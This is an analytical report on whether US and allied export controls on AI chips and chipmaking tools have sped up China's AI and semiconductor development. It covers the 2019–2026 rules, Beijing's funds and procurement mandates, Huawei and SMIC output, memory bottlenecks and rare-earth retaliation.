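# Does denying AI technology to a rival make it race faster? Chip export controls, China and exclusive AI alliances

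## What has been denied to China, and what would it mean for denial to speed up a rival?

Since 2019, and far more broadly since October 2022, the United States and several of its allies have kept advanced computer chips, and the machines that make them, from China. In 2026 the denial extended to some frontier AI models. Here, technology denial means a deliberate policy of this kind, and the excluded state is its target. Governments mostly carry it out through export controls, which are legal rules that require a seller to get a licence before supplying listed goods, software or know-how to certain buyers, and governments often refuse the licence.

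The chips matter because AI models take a great deal of computing power, or compute, to train and run. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says training GPT-4 took about 25,000 graphics processors and cites expert estimates that a single frontier model could take millions by 2030. Defenders of the controls expect a country without those chips to fall behind. Critics answer that a country that cannot buy chips will build its own, and that the controls make it self-sufficient sooner.

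### How an AI chip comes to exist

Engineers at a design firm such as Nvidia or AMD first use electronic design automation (EDA) software to lay out a chip's billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. Synopsys, Cadence and Mentor Graphics lead the market for that software. All three have their headquarters in the United States, though Germany's Siemens owns Mentor. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis of the October 2022 rules, points to another American advantage at the design stage, Nvidia's CUDA software, on which programmers build their AI code. Customers who leave Nvidia also give up CUDA, and have to re-solve many hard problems it had already solved. CSIS cites a Fubon Securities estimate that Nvidia had 95 per cent of AI chip sales in China.

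The design then goes to a fabrication plant, or fab, which builds the chip in layers on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung lead in advanced fabrication. Fabs label each generation of their process in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means a newer process. TSMC makes Nvidia's A100 on a 7 nm process and the later H100 on a custom 4 nm one. China's most advanced processor maker is the Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC).

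Lithography machines in a fab print each layer's pattern with light. Kwang and Lee, in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, describe two kinds. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use wavelengths such as 193 nm, and the immersion version adds a film of purified water between lens and wafer to sharpen the image. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light, which draws finer patterns in fewer steps. A fab without EUV can split one fine pattern over several DUV exposures, and TSMC was mass-producing 7 nm chips without EUV by 2018. But each extra exposure adds a risk of misalignment, so more chips come out unusable. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. Other tools deposit material on the wafer, etch it away and inspect the result, and American firms dominate many of these categories.

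An AI processor also needs fast memory beside it. Makers use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked DRAM memory chips. China still struggles to produce HBM, and the major DRAM producers are South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. Packaging firms then join the parts into one unit and test it. Much ordinary packaging already happens in China, as well as in Taiwan, Malaysia and other Asian economies.

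The United States can deny China advanced chips, even though it does not control the whole supply chain or make the scarcest machine in it, because advanced fabs everywhere depend on American tools. The US foreign direct product rule extends the licence requirement to goods that foreign companies make with American technology. TSMC must therefore turn away certain Chinese orders or risk losing its own supply of American equipment. This works, according to the legal note *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, because every high-end chip has some direct or indirect American connection and China lacks homemade substitutes of equal quality.

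### The controls from 2019 to 2026

In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip-design company, on its Entity List, a register of foreign parties that need a licence to receive American goods. The original charge was that Huawei had broken US sanctions on Iran and obstructed the investigation. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* reports that American firms kept selling Huawei chips that they made abroad, and that Huawei designed its own replacements and had TSMC manufacture them. In May and August 2020 the department closed those routes with the foreign direct product rule, though Huawei used the months in between to stockpile. The Dutch government also reportedly agreed informally in early 2020 to keep ASML's EUV machines out of China, and the department added SMIC to the Entity List that December.

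The rules of 7 October 2022 extended American controls from named Chinese companies to the whole country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the official announcement, covers high-end chips, supercomputers, chipmaking equipment and the help of American citizens and companies at advanced Chinese fabs. For processors, the threshold was 16 or 14 nm. According to CSIS's analysis, the rules also blocked the obvious workarounds. A Chinese firm that cannot buy from Nvidia might turn to a Chinese designer, but the designer needs American software and a foreign fab. A Chinese fab could take the order, but it needs American tools. A Chinese toolmaker could supply the fab instead, but it needs American components. The 2022 rules restricted the chips, the design software, the tools and the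 tool components.

Japan's controls on chipmaking equipment took effect in late July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September, with deliveries under existing licences allowed until 1 January 2024. For the period since, the fullest chronology is the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), written by the research arm of the US Congress. It records a pattern of rule, workaround and new rule:

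- **October 2023.** The 2022 rule had caught only chips that could exchange data with one another at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia cut that speed to 400 and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800. The new rule looked instead at total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's computing power, and at how densely the chip packs it. Nvidia then designed the weaker H20.
- **December 2024.** Washington added country-wide controls on HBM and on advanced packaging tools, applied the foreign direct product rule to more equipment, and put 140 Chinese and China-linked entities on the Entity List.
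- **2025 and early 2026.** The second Trump administration tightened and loosened in turn. It rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, its predecessor's plan to ration chips by groups of countries. It restricted design software in May 2025 and lifted the restriction in July, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets. It blocked the H20 and then approved it, and early in 2026 it opened a path for the stronger H200.
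- **November 2026.** A new rule addresses Chinese use of advanced chips in other countries' data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, dates its entry into force to 19 November.

This record makes it hard to treat the controls as one event with one effect. The limits on Chinese firms have changed repeatedly, often after months of warning.

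### What officials said they wanted

In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that writes these rules, justified them by China's use of advanced chips for weapons, military planning, surveillance and human rights abuses. Three weeks earlier, Sullivan (2022) had stated a broader aim in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*. He described the old policy as a "sliding scale" on which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead, and said it must now keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

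Under the sliding scale, the level China was permitted rose with the frontier, so Chinese buyers could expect better chips every few years. A policy of keeping the largest possible lead gives them no such expectation, which matters for whether denial speeds China up. Some of the 2022 rules went further. CSIS's analysts read the equipment controls as an attempt to push Chinese chipmaking below the level it had already reached.

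By December 2024, the United States was also targeting China's self-reliance. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quoted Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on the aim to "impair the PRC's ability to indigenize the production of advanced technologies", meaning its ability to replace foreign technology with technology designed and made at home. The National Law Review's *BIS Unveils New Semiconductor Rules Against China* (2024) lists two objectives, slowing China's advanced AI and restricting its home-grown chip industry. These can conflict. Selling China good chips may keep its firms dependent on American suppliers while helping its AI developers, and refusing to sell may do the reverse. The Congressional Research Service reports that some who lobby Congress want to lift the chip controls, partly to keep Chinese firms reliant on American ones, while others warn that sales would fill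 the gaps in China's own production.

### Four claims that can come apart

Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell state the case that denial backfires in CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*. The controls, they argue, led China to double down on development efforts that it already subsidised heavily, and those efforts "could well produce breakthrough technologies" that leapfrog the present state of the art. The doubling down is a statement about how hard China tries. The leapfrogging is a statement about results, and they offer it only as a possibility. People who say that denial accelerates a rival may mean any of the following:

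- **Effort:** the excluded state puts more money, talent and political attention into the technology.
- **Independence:** it comes to rely less on foreign suppliers.
- **Arrival:** it reaches frontier AI at an earlier date than it otherwise would.
- **Care:** it accepts a thinner safety margin, meaning less time, money and restraint spent on making a system safe before building or releasing it.

Each of these compares the actual world with a counterfactual, a world without the controls that nobody can observe. A before-and-after comparison is a poor guide to that world. In August 2023, ten months after the October 2022 rules, Huawei launched a phone with a 7 nm chip made by SMIC. The rules cannot have started SMIC's work on that process, even though the phone came out after them, because SMIC had been working on it since at least early 2020 and was selling simpler 7 nm chips by July 2022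 at the latest.

Earlier controls are harder to rule out, because they both helped and hindered SMIC. The 2020 rules cut Huawei off from TSMC and so gave SMIC a large customer it might never have won in open competition. But according to industry sources who spoke to CSIS, ASML had been about to ship EUV machines to China, and SMIC planned to develop its EUV process with European laboratories. Without any controls, SMIC might have had fewer orders from Huawei but much better machines. Whether it would have reached 7 nm earlier or later is a matter of judgement, and the answer also depends on whether the comparison is with no controls at all or with only those in force before October 2022.

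Measuring effort has the same problem, though it is milder. China set up a national chip fund in 2014, well before Huawei's listing, so the relevant measure is how much more Beijing spent than it would have anyway. Firms also reacted to controls before they took effect. The memory maker YMTC began preparing in 2019, three and a half years before its listing in December 2022. A comparison that starts in 2022 would wrongly count that preparation as part of the normal trend.

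More effort does not guarantee independence. In 2020 Wilbur Ross, then commerce secretary, said that Huawei had stepped up its indigenization effort but was "still dependent on U.S. technologies". Three years later CSIS judged that Huawei had most likely designed its 7 nm phone chip with pirated American software, and that SMIC had clearly made the chip with American equipment. Before the controls, too, Beijing pursued self-reliance partly by buying American machines. China adopted its goal of a world-leading domestic chip industry in 2014, and direct US exports of chipmaking equipment to China grew from $1.4 billion that year to $6.8 billion in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service.

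A state that puts in more effort does not necessarily finish sooner. Suppose a project needs an amount of work W, the state applies effort E each year, and each unit of effort completes p units of work. The project then takes W/(E × p) years. Denial may raise E, but it also lowers p, because engineers have worse tools and fewer chips, and raises W, because they must reinvent what they would have bought. If effort rises by half and each unit of effort achieves half as much, the project takes a third longer even with W unchanged. Effort would have to double to keep the original date. These numbers are invented, but Huawei's experience fits the pattern. In late 2018 it was one of two companies in the world selling phones with 7 nm processors, which TSMC made for it. It took about five years of intense effort to get back to 7 nm, in a 5G phone released in 2023, though it had gained some independence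 because a Chinese manufacturer now made the processor.

Denial brings the date forward only if p recovers and eventually overtakes its old path. Critics of the first chip restrictions in September 2022 described how that might happen. Money that Chinese customers had spent at Nvidia would go to Chinese designers, who would gain the scale to improve their chips and in time catch up. CSIS agreed that this reasoning applied to a ban on chips alone. It saw the controls on software, tools and components as Washington's answer to the problem, since extra revenue is of little use to designers who cannot get their chips made.

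Two CSIS publications disagree about when the controls will hurt China most. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell regard the controls as a short-term setback that Chinese innovation will overcome. Harithas says China can gather enough chips to match today's largest training runs, and that the shortage will hurt later, when training one model takes millions of processors. Under either account, a study that stops after three years could mislead. When China reaches a given level of AI is also a separate question from the capability gap, the distance between leader and follower. If competition speeds up both countries, China could reach that level sooner than it otherwise would have and still be further behind, which would achieve Sullivan's aim and also prove his critics right.

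Care is the least tied to the other three. A government that believes it is losing might cut safety testing and still arrive late, and one that spends heavily on chip factories need not change how its laboratories test their models. Chinese developers' caution should be compared with how cautious they would have been with free access to American chips, when they would still have had rivals at home and abroad to keep up with. Evidence may also grow scarcer as denial goes on. Harithas expects Beijing to conceal both weaknesses and breakthroughs, so Washington might learn of a major advance only a year or two afterwards. Skipped safety tests are harder to detect than new chips, which sometimes turn up in phones that outsiders take apart, because they leave nothing to inspect.

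## How did Beijing's self-reliance policy change as the controls tightened?

Chinese leaders made "indigenous" innovation a national direction in 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). That was thirteen years before Washington added Huawei to the Entity List. By 2015 they also had a chip fund and a target for domestically made chips. The controls therefore cannot explain why Beijing wanted its own chip industry, but they might explain why it has spent more since, or why Chinese firms have started buying domestic chips.

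### The programme before 2019

In June 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for building a world-class chip industry. That September the government set up the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. Made in China 2025, a plan for upgrading ten manufacturing sectors, followed in May 2015. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, by the same three analysts who argue that denial backfires, estimates that about $150 billion of public money has gone into the effort. Chinese suppliers were supposed to meet 70 per cent of the country's chip demand by the end of 2025 but met about 30 per cent.

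The Big Fund mostly buys shares in chip companies, with money from the finance ministry, state banks and state-owned firms. A fab costs billions of dollars and may earn nothing for years, so private investors either demand a high return or stay away. A state shareholder can accept a low return and wait a decade for it, which lowers the company's cost of capital. Banks and local governments also tend to lend more readily to state-backed firms.

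The programme's weak point was that cheap capital did not create demand for its products. Chinese companies had resisted decades of official pressure to buy Chinese chips because foreign ones were better. Chinese toolmakers held only 10 to 15 per cent of their home market before the controls tightened, according to CSIS.

### What each round added in money and organisation

Chinese officials were already raising up to $31.5 billion for the second national fund in March 2018, Bloomberg reported at the time, fourteen months before the Huawei listing of May 2019. The government registered the fund in October 2019 with about 204 billion yuan, or $29 billion, which was no more than officials had planned before the listing.

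Official language hardened early, and an American step may have contributed. In April 2018 the Commerce Department cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms manufacturer, from American parts for about three months. In May Xi Jinping told scientists that China could not get core technologies by asking, buying or begging for them. In August 2020, between the two rules that closed Huawei's route to TSMC, the State Council exempted the more advanced fabs from corporate income tax for up to ten years. Chipmakers had received tax breaks since 2000, but the new ones were more generous. A bigger change came that October, when the Communist Party made technological self-reliance the "strategic support" for national development as a whole. The 14th Five-Year Plan adopted the phrase in 2021.

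Beijing's policy also relies on a "new whole-nation system". Under the original version, planners concentrated the country's scientists and factories on a few goals, such as the atomic bomb. In the new version, the leadership still picks the bottlenecks, but it spreads the work over state laboratories, universities and private companies that also have to survive in a market. The phrase predates the American controls of October 2022. Party documents had applied it to core technologies by October 2019, and Xi chaired the meeting that approved a plan to strengthen the system on 6 September 2022, a month before the controls came out.

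The party's Central Science and Technology Commission, which sits above the ministries and directs research policy, is more likely to have resulted from the 2022 rules. The leadership announced it in March 2023, five months after the rules, and nothing quite like it had existed before. But the same reorganisation created a party commission for finance, where no foreign government had cut China off from anything. Xi was generally moving power from ministries to the party, so the science commission might well have been created without the rules.

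The third national fund, in May 2024, was the largest by far, at 344 billion yuan or about $47.5 billion. The government also registered it for a longer life than the first two, which makes the increase look different:

| Fund | Registered | Capital (billion yuan) | Term | Capital per year of term (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | September 2014 | 139 | 10 years | 14 |
| Second | October 2019 | 204 | 10 years | 20 |
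| Third | May 2024 | 344 | 15 years | 23 |

Fund managers do not invest equal amounts each year, so the yearly figures in the last column are only a rough guide. The third fund is 69 per cent larger than the second in total, but only about 12 per cent larger per year. The bigger yearly increase came with the second fund, whose size officials had largely settled before the controls began. The national funds are therefore weak evidence that the controls made Beijing spend much more, although local governments and state banks also spend heavily, and their totals are harder to trace.

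China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, in March 2026. The government promises to use "unconventional measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in integrated circuits and several other fields, according to *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation by EUCLERA, a project on Chinese law. The Congressional Research Service translates the first phrase as "extraordinary measures". Under the plan, officials can open a problem to any team that thinks it can solve it, have several teams compete on the same problem, or pay the subsidy only after the work succeeds.

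The plan's chip goals cover mature and advanced manufacturing, equipment, materials, components, high-performance processors and high-density memory. A separate entry on AI adds high-performance AI chips and the software to run on them. Together, these goals nearly match what the United States had restricted by December 2024, though China had wanted most of these technologies long before. Neither entry sets a self-sufficiency target to replace the missed 70 per cent goal, although the same plan sets one of 85 per cent for seeds.

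The tone has changed as well. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) quotes the researcher Meicen Sun, who remembers science policymakers five years earlier worrying about falling too far behind the United States, whereas the new plan struck many researchers as confident. *Weekly China Insight* (2026), by the consultancy Kreab, compares the two plans and finds that the new one puts less emphasis on chip self-sufficiency as the measure of success and more on spreading AI and computing through the economy. This shift is odd if denial alone was driving the policy, since denial should have made Beijing more preoccupied with the chips themselves.

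### Guaranteed buyers

Procurement rules create demand, which the earlier programme had failed to do. A fab finds and fixes defects by running large numbers of wafers, and programmers write good software for a processor only once they have to use it. A new supplier without customers gets neither the production volume nor the software, so it stays behind. When the state orders others to buy from the supplier, it gains revenue and practice at once, but the buyers have to use a worse product.

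The main orders came after the 2022 controls:

- **Telecoms.** In 2024 the industry ministry reportedly told telecom operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027, according to CSIS.
- **Data centres.** China banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres in late 2025, as The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026) recounts at second hand. Reuters reported at the time that projects less than 30 per cent complete had to take out foreign chips they had already installed.
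- **Fabs.** In December 2025 Reuters reported, from unnamed sources, that chipmakers seeking approval for new capacity had to show that at least half of their equipment would be Chinese. Officials had published no such rule, and they relaxed it for advanced production lines where Chinese tools did not yet exist.

Constantin (2026), in *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*, describes a draft five-year plan that may bring a still larger order, for a national network of AI data centres running on 80 per cent home-grown technology. The quota only helps if Chinese firms can make enough chips, and James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, doubts that domestic production can keep up with the plan's 2028 timeline.

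Beijing had tried before to make companies buy Chinese technology. In 2014 China's banking regulator drew up rules requiring banks to move most of their equipment to "secure and controllable" technology, which foreign suppliers understood to mean Chinese technology. Banks and foreign governments objected, and the regulator suspended the rules in April 2015. A decade later Beijing was imposing stricter rules on more industries and keeping them in place. Its aims had changed less than its willingness to make Chinese companies pay for them, and the companies had a new reason to comply.

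### How much of this did the controls cause?

Chinese buyers' new fear of losing their foreign suppliers is the strongest part of the case that denial accelerated indigenization. CSIS's analysts argue that, by creating this fear, the controls did what decades of industrial policy could not. Even a firm that preferred American chips had to support a Chinese supplier as insurance. The analysts concede that there are no comprehensive data on the pace of localization. Some of the shift they attribute to the controls must also come from Beijing's own orders and from improvements in Chinese products. But their explanation is plausible, and it accounts for why the same subsidies worked better after 2022 than before.

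Events in November 2026 come closer to a direct test, because companies began revising their budgets within weeks of an American rule. After Washington restricted Chinese use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, Tencent began considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to domestic suppliers, according to *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on unnamed sources. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027. Alibaba and ByteDance were making similar changes. The same sources expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, and one expected Tencent to spend less in 2027 than in 2026. So denial was shifting spending towards Chinese chips while reducing the total. Chinese chipmakers may benefit from this while the AI developers who buy from them lose.

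Beijing kept steering firms towards domestic chips after Washington reopened sales of Nvidia's H200, as Oxford Economics' *US chip exports unlikely to derail China's local production push* (2026) had expected. This may mean that Beijing would have pursued self-reliance even without the controls. But the change in procurement is better explained by a lasting effect of the controls. Once Washington had shown that it would cut off supply, Beijing could not fully trust a later offer to sell, because the next administration might withdraw it. An anonymous scholar who advises the Chinese government on AI told The Straits Times (*Jensen Huang is back*) that he and others saw the curbs as "giving us a window period to grow ourselves", which would give Beijing some reason not to want the controls lifted too soon.

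The controls probably did little to create the self-reliance programme or its national funds. They did more to get Chinese companies to buy the programme's products, and to let Beijing impose costs on those companies that it had backed away from imposing in 2015.

### What Ren Zhengfei and Xu Zhijun had reason to say

On 17 February 2025 Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, told Xi at a meeting with technology executives that recent breakthroughs had eased his worries about the controls. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that he said he was leading a network of more than 2,000 Chinese companies that aimed for over 70 per cent self-sufficiency by 2028. China was about to miss a 70 per cent target for 2025, though Ren's goal was broader because it covered the whole semiconductor value chain and not just finished chips.

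Ren was talking to the man whose government supports that network, so he had good reason to sound confident, but CSIS still advises taking the prediction seriously. He was more modest in public that June. Lim (2025) reports that he cautioned against making too much of Huawei's progress, and the *People's Daily* ran its front-page interview with him, which ChinaTalk published in translation, under a headline praising openness. American and Chinese negotiators were meeting in London that week, and playing down Huawei's strength may have suited the Chinese side, which wanted the restrictions eased.

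Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chairman, went further in 2026 and thanked the United States. Without American pressure on the country and its industry, he said, "we wouldn't have done something like this". The June commentary *Higher walls, stronger innovation*, in the state-run People's Daily, built its argument around his remark and summed up the official line as "pressure in, innovation out". This line is useful to Beijing because it suggests to Chinese readers that hardship is producing results and to American readers that the controls are pointless.

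Xu also had a commercial interest. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei chairman thanks the US for export restrictions on chips*, he was answering a question about how Huawei had developed LogicFolding, its new chip design. Gong (2026), in *Huawei's 'Tau Scaling Law' promises high-end chip performance on mature nodes*, reports for Chinese state television that at about the same time Xu was urging other chipmakers to adopt Huawei's design method, which he said would get cutting-edge performance out of 7 nm-class processes.

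Xu is still a good witness to Huawei's own choices. When Huawei could order chips made with TSMC's newest process, it had little need to improve an older one. His remark supports the claim that denial redirected Huawei's effort, but it doesn't show whether Huawei ended up further ahead than it would have been with access to TSMC. TechRadar reports that he was not elated, because the company remains some years behind.

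### The rare-earth countermeasures

Beijing also began restricting its own exports in return. Its first large countermeasure came in December 2024, after that month's American chip controls, when China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. Observers widely saw this as retaliation, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The ban did not cover rare earths, a group of 17 metals for which China does most of the world's refining. Some of them are essential for strong magnets in cars, wind turbines and missiles.

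China's rare-earth controls of April 2025 had a different trigger, President Trump's new tariffs. They required exporters to get a licence for each sale of seven elements. China used the resulting magnet shortage to regain access to American chip-design software that July, but it had lost that access only weeks earlier, in the same dispute.

At the end of September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security published its Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions from companies on the Entity List to many of their affiliates. In October, Beijing then added five more rare earths to its export controls and, for the first time, claimed authority over foreign-made products containing Chinese rare earths. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out that the United States had long claimed this kind of authority over semiconductors. Trump threatened an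 extra 100 per cent tariff, then agreed on a truce with Xi when they met in Busan, South Korea.

Under the truce, Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule in exchange for China suspending the rare-earth restrictions, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). Washington also held off the 100 per cent tariff, according to Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026), a Brazilian report. Both governments later extended their suspensions to 10 January 2027. China kept the April licensing system in force throughout, so it can still slow shipments of those seven elements without announcing anything new.

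Beijing had therefore stopped a new American rule about six weeks after it appeared, which spending on fabs could not have done. But it had not got the older chip controls removed. In September 2026 the US trade representative said that national-security export controls had not been up for negotiation in talks with China, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit*. In the same article, Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, predicted that Beijing would treat any new control as a breach of the Busan deal and retaliate strongly by restricting rare earth exports.

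Washington announced such a control, the rule on foreign data centres, on 16 November 2026. Eight days later China's commerce ministry extended the suspension of part of its controls on exports to the United States until 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Beijing may have been saving its leverage for the trade talks, or it may have decided that the rule was not worth ending the truce over. Using that leverage also has a drawback that critics of the chip controls would recognise, since American officials now urge other countries to build supply chains that do not depend on China.

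## How much chipmaking capacity has China gained, and how much of it is due to the controls?

Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, will produce about 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. These chips are weaker than Nvidia's, so Epoch AI converts both companies' output into the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, which means Huawei produces less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6 per cent at the top of Epoch AI's range.

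Earlier forecasters underestimated how many chips Huawei would make. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reported a target of 400,000 for 2025, half of what Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* treated 800,000 as a very aggressive assumption. But it also calculated that even if Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, its computing power would fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's to 2 per cent, because Nvidia's output is growing too and its chips are improving faster.

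### What goes into an Ascend chip

An Ascend chip combines processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, with memory. Epoch AI built its 2026 estimate from the memory that Huawei could get:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
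| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips contain Chinese HBM, and about a third still depend on foreign HBM.

Until recently the processor dies were foreign as well. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, noted in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) that every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. China might not yet have made such chips in volume. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC now makes Huawei's Ascend 950PR on its N+3 process, without EUV machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. If Epoch AI is right about the mix of chips, more than a million of Huawei's 2026 chips have processors from SMIC.

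### SMIC's processors and the lithography bottleneck

Tom's Hardware classes SMIC's N+3 process as 7 nm, while Epoch AI places it between 5 and 7 nm. Transistor density is more informative than these labels. N+3 fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips. SMIC's next process should be only about 20 per cent denser, and Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay near this level until the end of the decade. The Kirin 9030 Pro, a phone processor made by SMIC, was China's most advanced home-made chip when it came out in late 2025. Kwang and Lee report that the research firm SemiAnalysis compared its performance to that of a three-year-old flagship Android phone.

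SMIC also discards a larger share of its chips than TSMC. Blablová and Rahman put its reported yield, the share of chips that are usable, at under 50 per cent at 7 nm, compared with 90 per cent for TSMC. The Institute for Progress cited yield estimates of 5 to 20 per cent for Ascend chips.

The larger a die is, the more likely a defect is to ruin it. If defects land at random, with an average of D per square millimetre, a die of area A has none with probability e^(−DA). Epoch AI assumes a 70 per cent yield for a phone processor of 137 square millimetres, and calculates that an 800 square millimetre die from the same production line would yield 12 per cent. This probably explains why Huawei moved from two dies of about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to two of about 400 in the 950. At the same assumed defect rate, about 18 per cent of the larger dies would work, compared with 35 per cent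 of the smaller ones. Huawei could then use about twice as much of each wafer, but each chip has less silicon for computing.

SMIC reportedly wants to raise its 7 and 5 nm output fivefold over two years, to 100,000 wafers a month. According to the Hindustan Times, SMIC is expanding slowly, largely because it has trouble getting high-end tools.

Chinese toolmakers may be able to help with some of them. Kwang and Lee repeat a claim that China has begun mass-producing its own immersion DUV machines. These would protect SMIC if the United States and its allies stopped selling such machines to China, as the Institute for Progress recommends. They would not print finer patterns than foreign immersion machines do, which would take an EUV machine. CSIS says a laboratory in Shenzhen has reportedly built one with former ASML engineers and parts from older ASML machines. Epoch AI doubts that Chinese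 versions of the most advanced lithography machines will arrive before 2030.

### The memory bottleneck

For now, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei more than lithography does. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has begun producing HBM3, the generation that South Korean firms started shipping in 2022, but the Hindustan Times reports that only a fifth of that output is usable. HBM is made by stacking memory dies, and one bad layer or connection can spoil the whole stack. If each of eight layers succeeds 82 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the stack works only 20 per cent of the time.

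Huawei has relied on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million HBM stacks before the December 2024 controls, enough for one to two million Ascend chips, and Epoch AI expects the stock to run out in 2026. Huawei built the 950PR without HBM. Its replacement memory moves data half as fast as the 910C's, so Huawei designed the chip for the stage in which a model processes a user's prompt. That stage requires a lot of calculation but moves less data to and from memory than generating the answer does.

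SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise the number of wafers it starts for HBM from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 a month by the end of 2028. In Epoch AI's model, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Meanwhile, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 times to 9 times. Multiplied together, these ratios give Nvidia about 200 times the computing power that Huawei could produce with Chinese HBM alone in 2026, and about 100 times in 2028. By 2028, Huawei's weaker processors are nearly as serious a problem for it as the shortage of memory.

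Epoch AI also modeled an optimistic case for 2030, in which China has about 18 times as much HBM capacity as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e a year, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia should make in 2028.

Huawei plans to double its chips' performance with each of the next two generations. SMIC's process will contribute little, so Huawei has to put larger dies, or more of them, into each package. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, would come close to the peak performance of Nvidia's B200 from late 2024. Huawei is more competitive at connecting chips, and it plans to ship systems with up to 8,192 of them at the end of 2026, though messages between distant chips may be delayed. In 2030 it plans to start using LogicFolding to build Ascend processors in stacked layers. China can still import most of the bonding tools this requires, which Epoch AI thinks probably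 influenced Huawei's choice.

### Why 90 per cent and 2 per cent can both be right

People who argue about the controls quote very different numbers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, opposes the controls and complains of lost market share. The research firm IDC counted about two million AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, 34 per cent of them from Nvidia and 28 per cent from Huawei (Baptista and Pan, *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*). TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that Chinese suppliers will take nearly 90 per cent of the country's high-end AI chip market this year.

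Supporters of the controls focus on output. In October 2025 the Institute for Progress projected that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, about 1 to 2 per cent of the 6.89 million it projected for American firms. David Feith of the Hudson Institute repeated these figures to a Senate committee in June 2026, in testimony published in *AI and the American Dream* (Feith 2026).

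Market share compares Chinese chips with everything sold in China, while the output figure compares them with everything American firms make. A simplified example shows how far apart the results can be. The Institute for Progress counts five Ascend 910Cs as one B300, so its upper estimate of 160,000 B300-equivalents corresponds to 800,000 Ascend chips. Suppose that these are the only Chinese AI chips and that the number of imported chips varies:

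| Foreign chips reaching China | Chinese share of China's market | Chinese output compared with US output |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200,000 | 40% | 2.3% |
| 800,000 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 90,000 | 90% | 2.3% |

The domestic share rises from 40 to 90 per cent because Chinese customers end up with 1.1 million fewer chips, not because Chinese factories make more.

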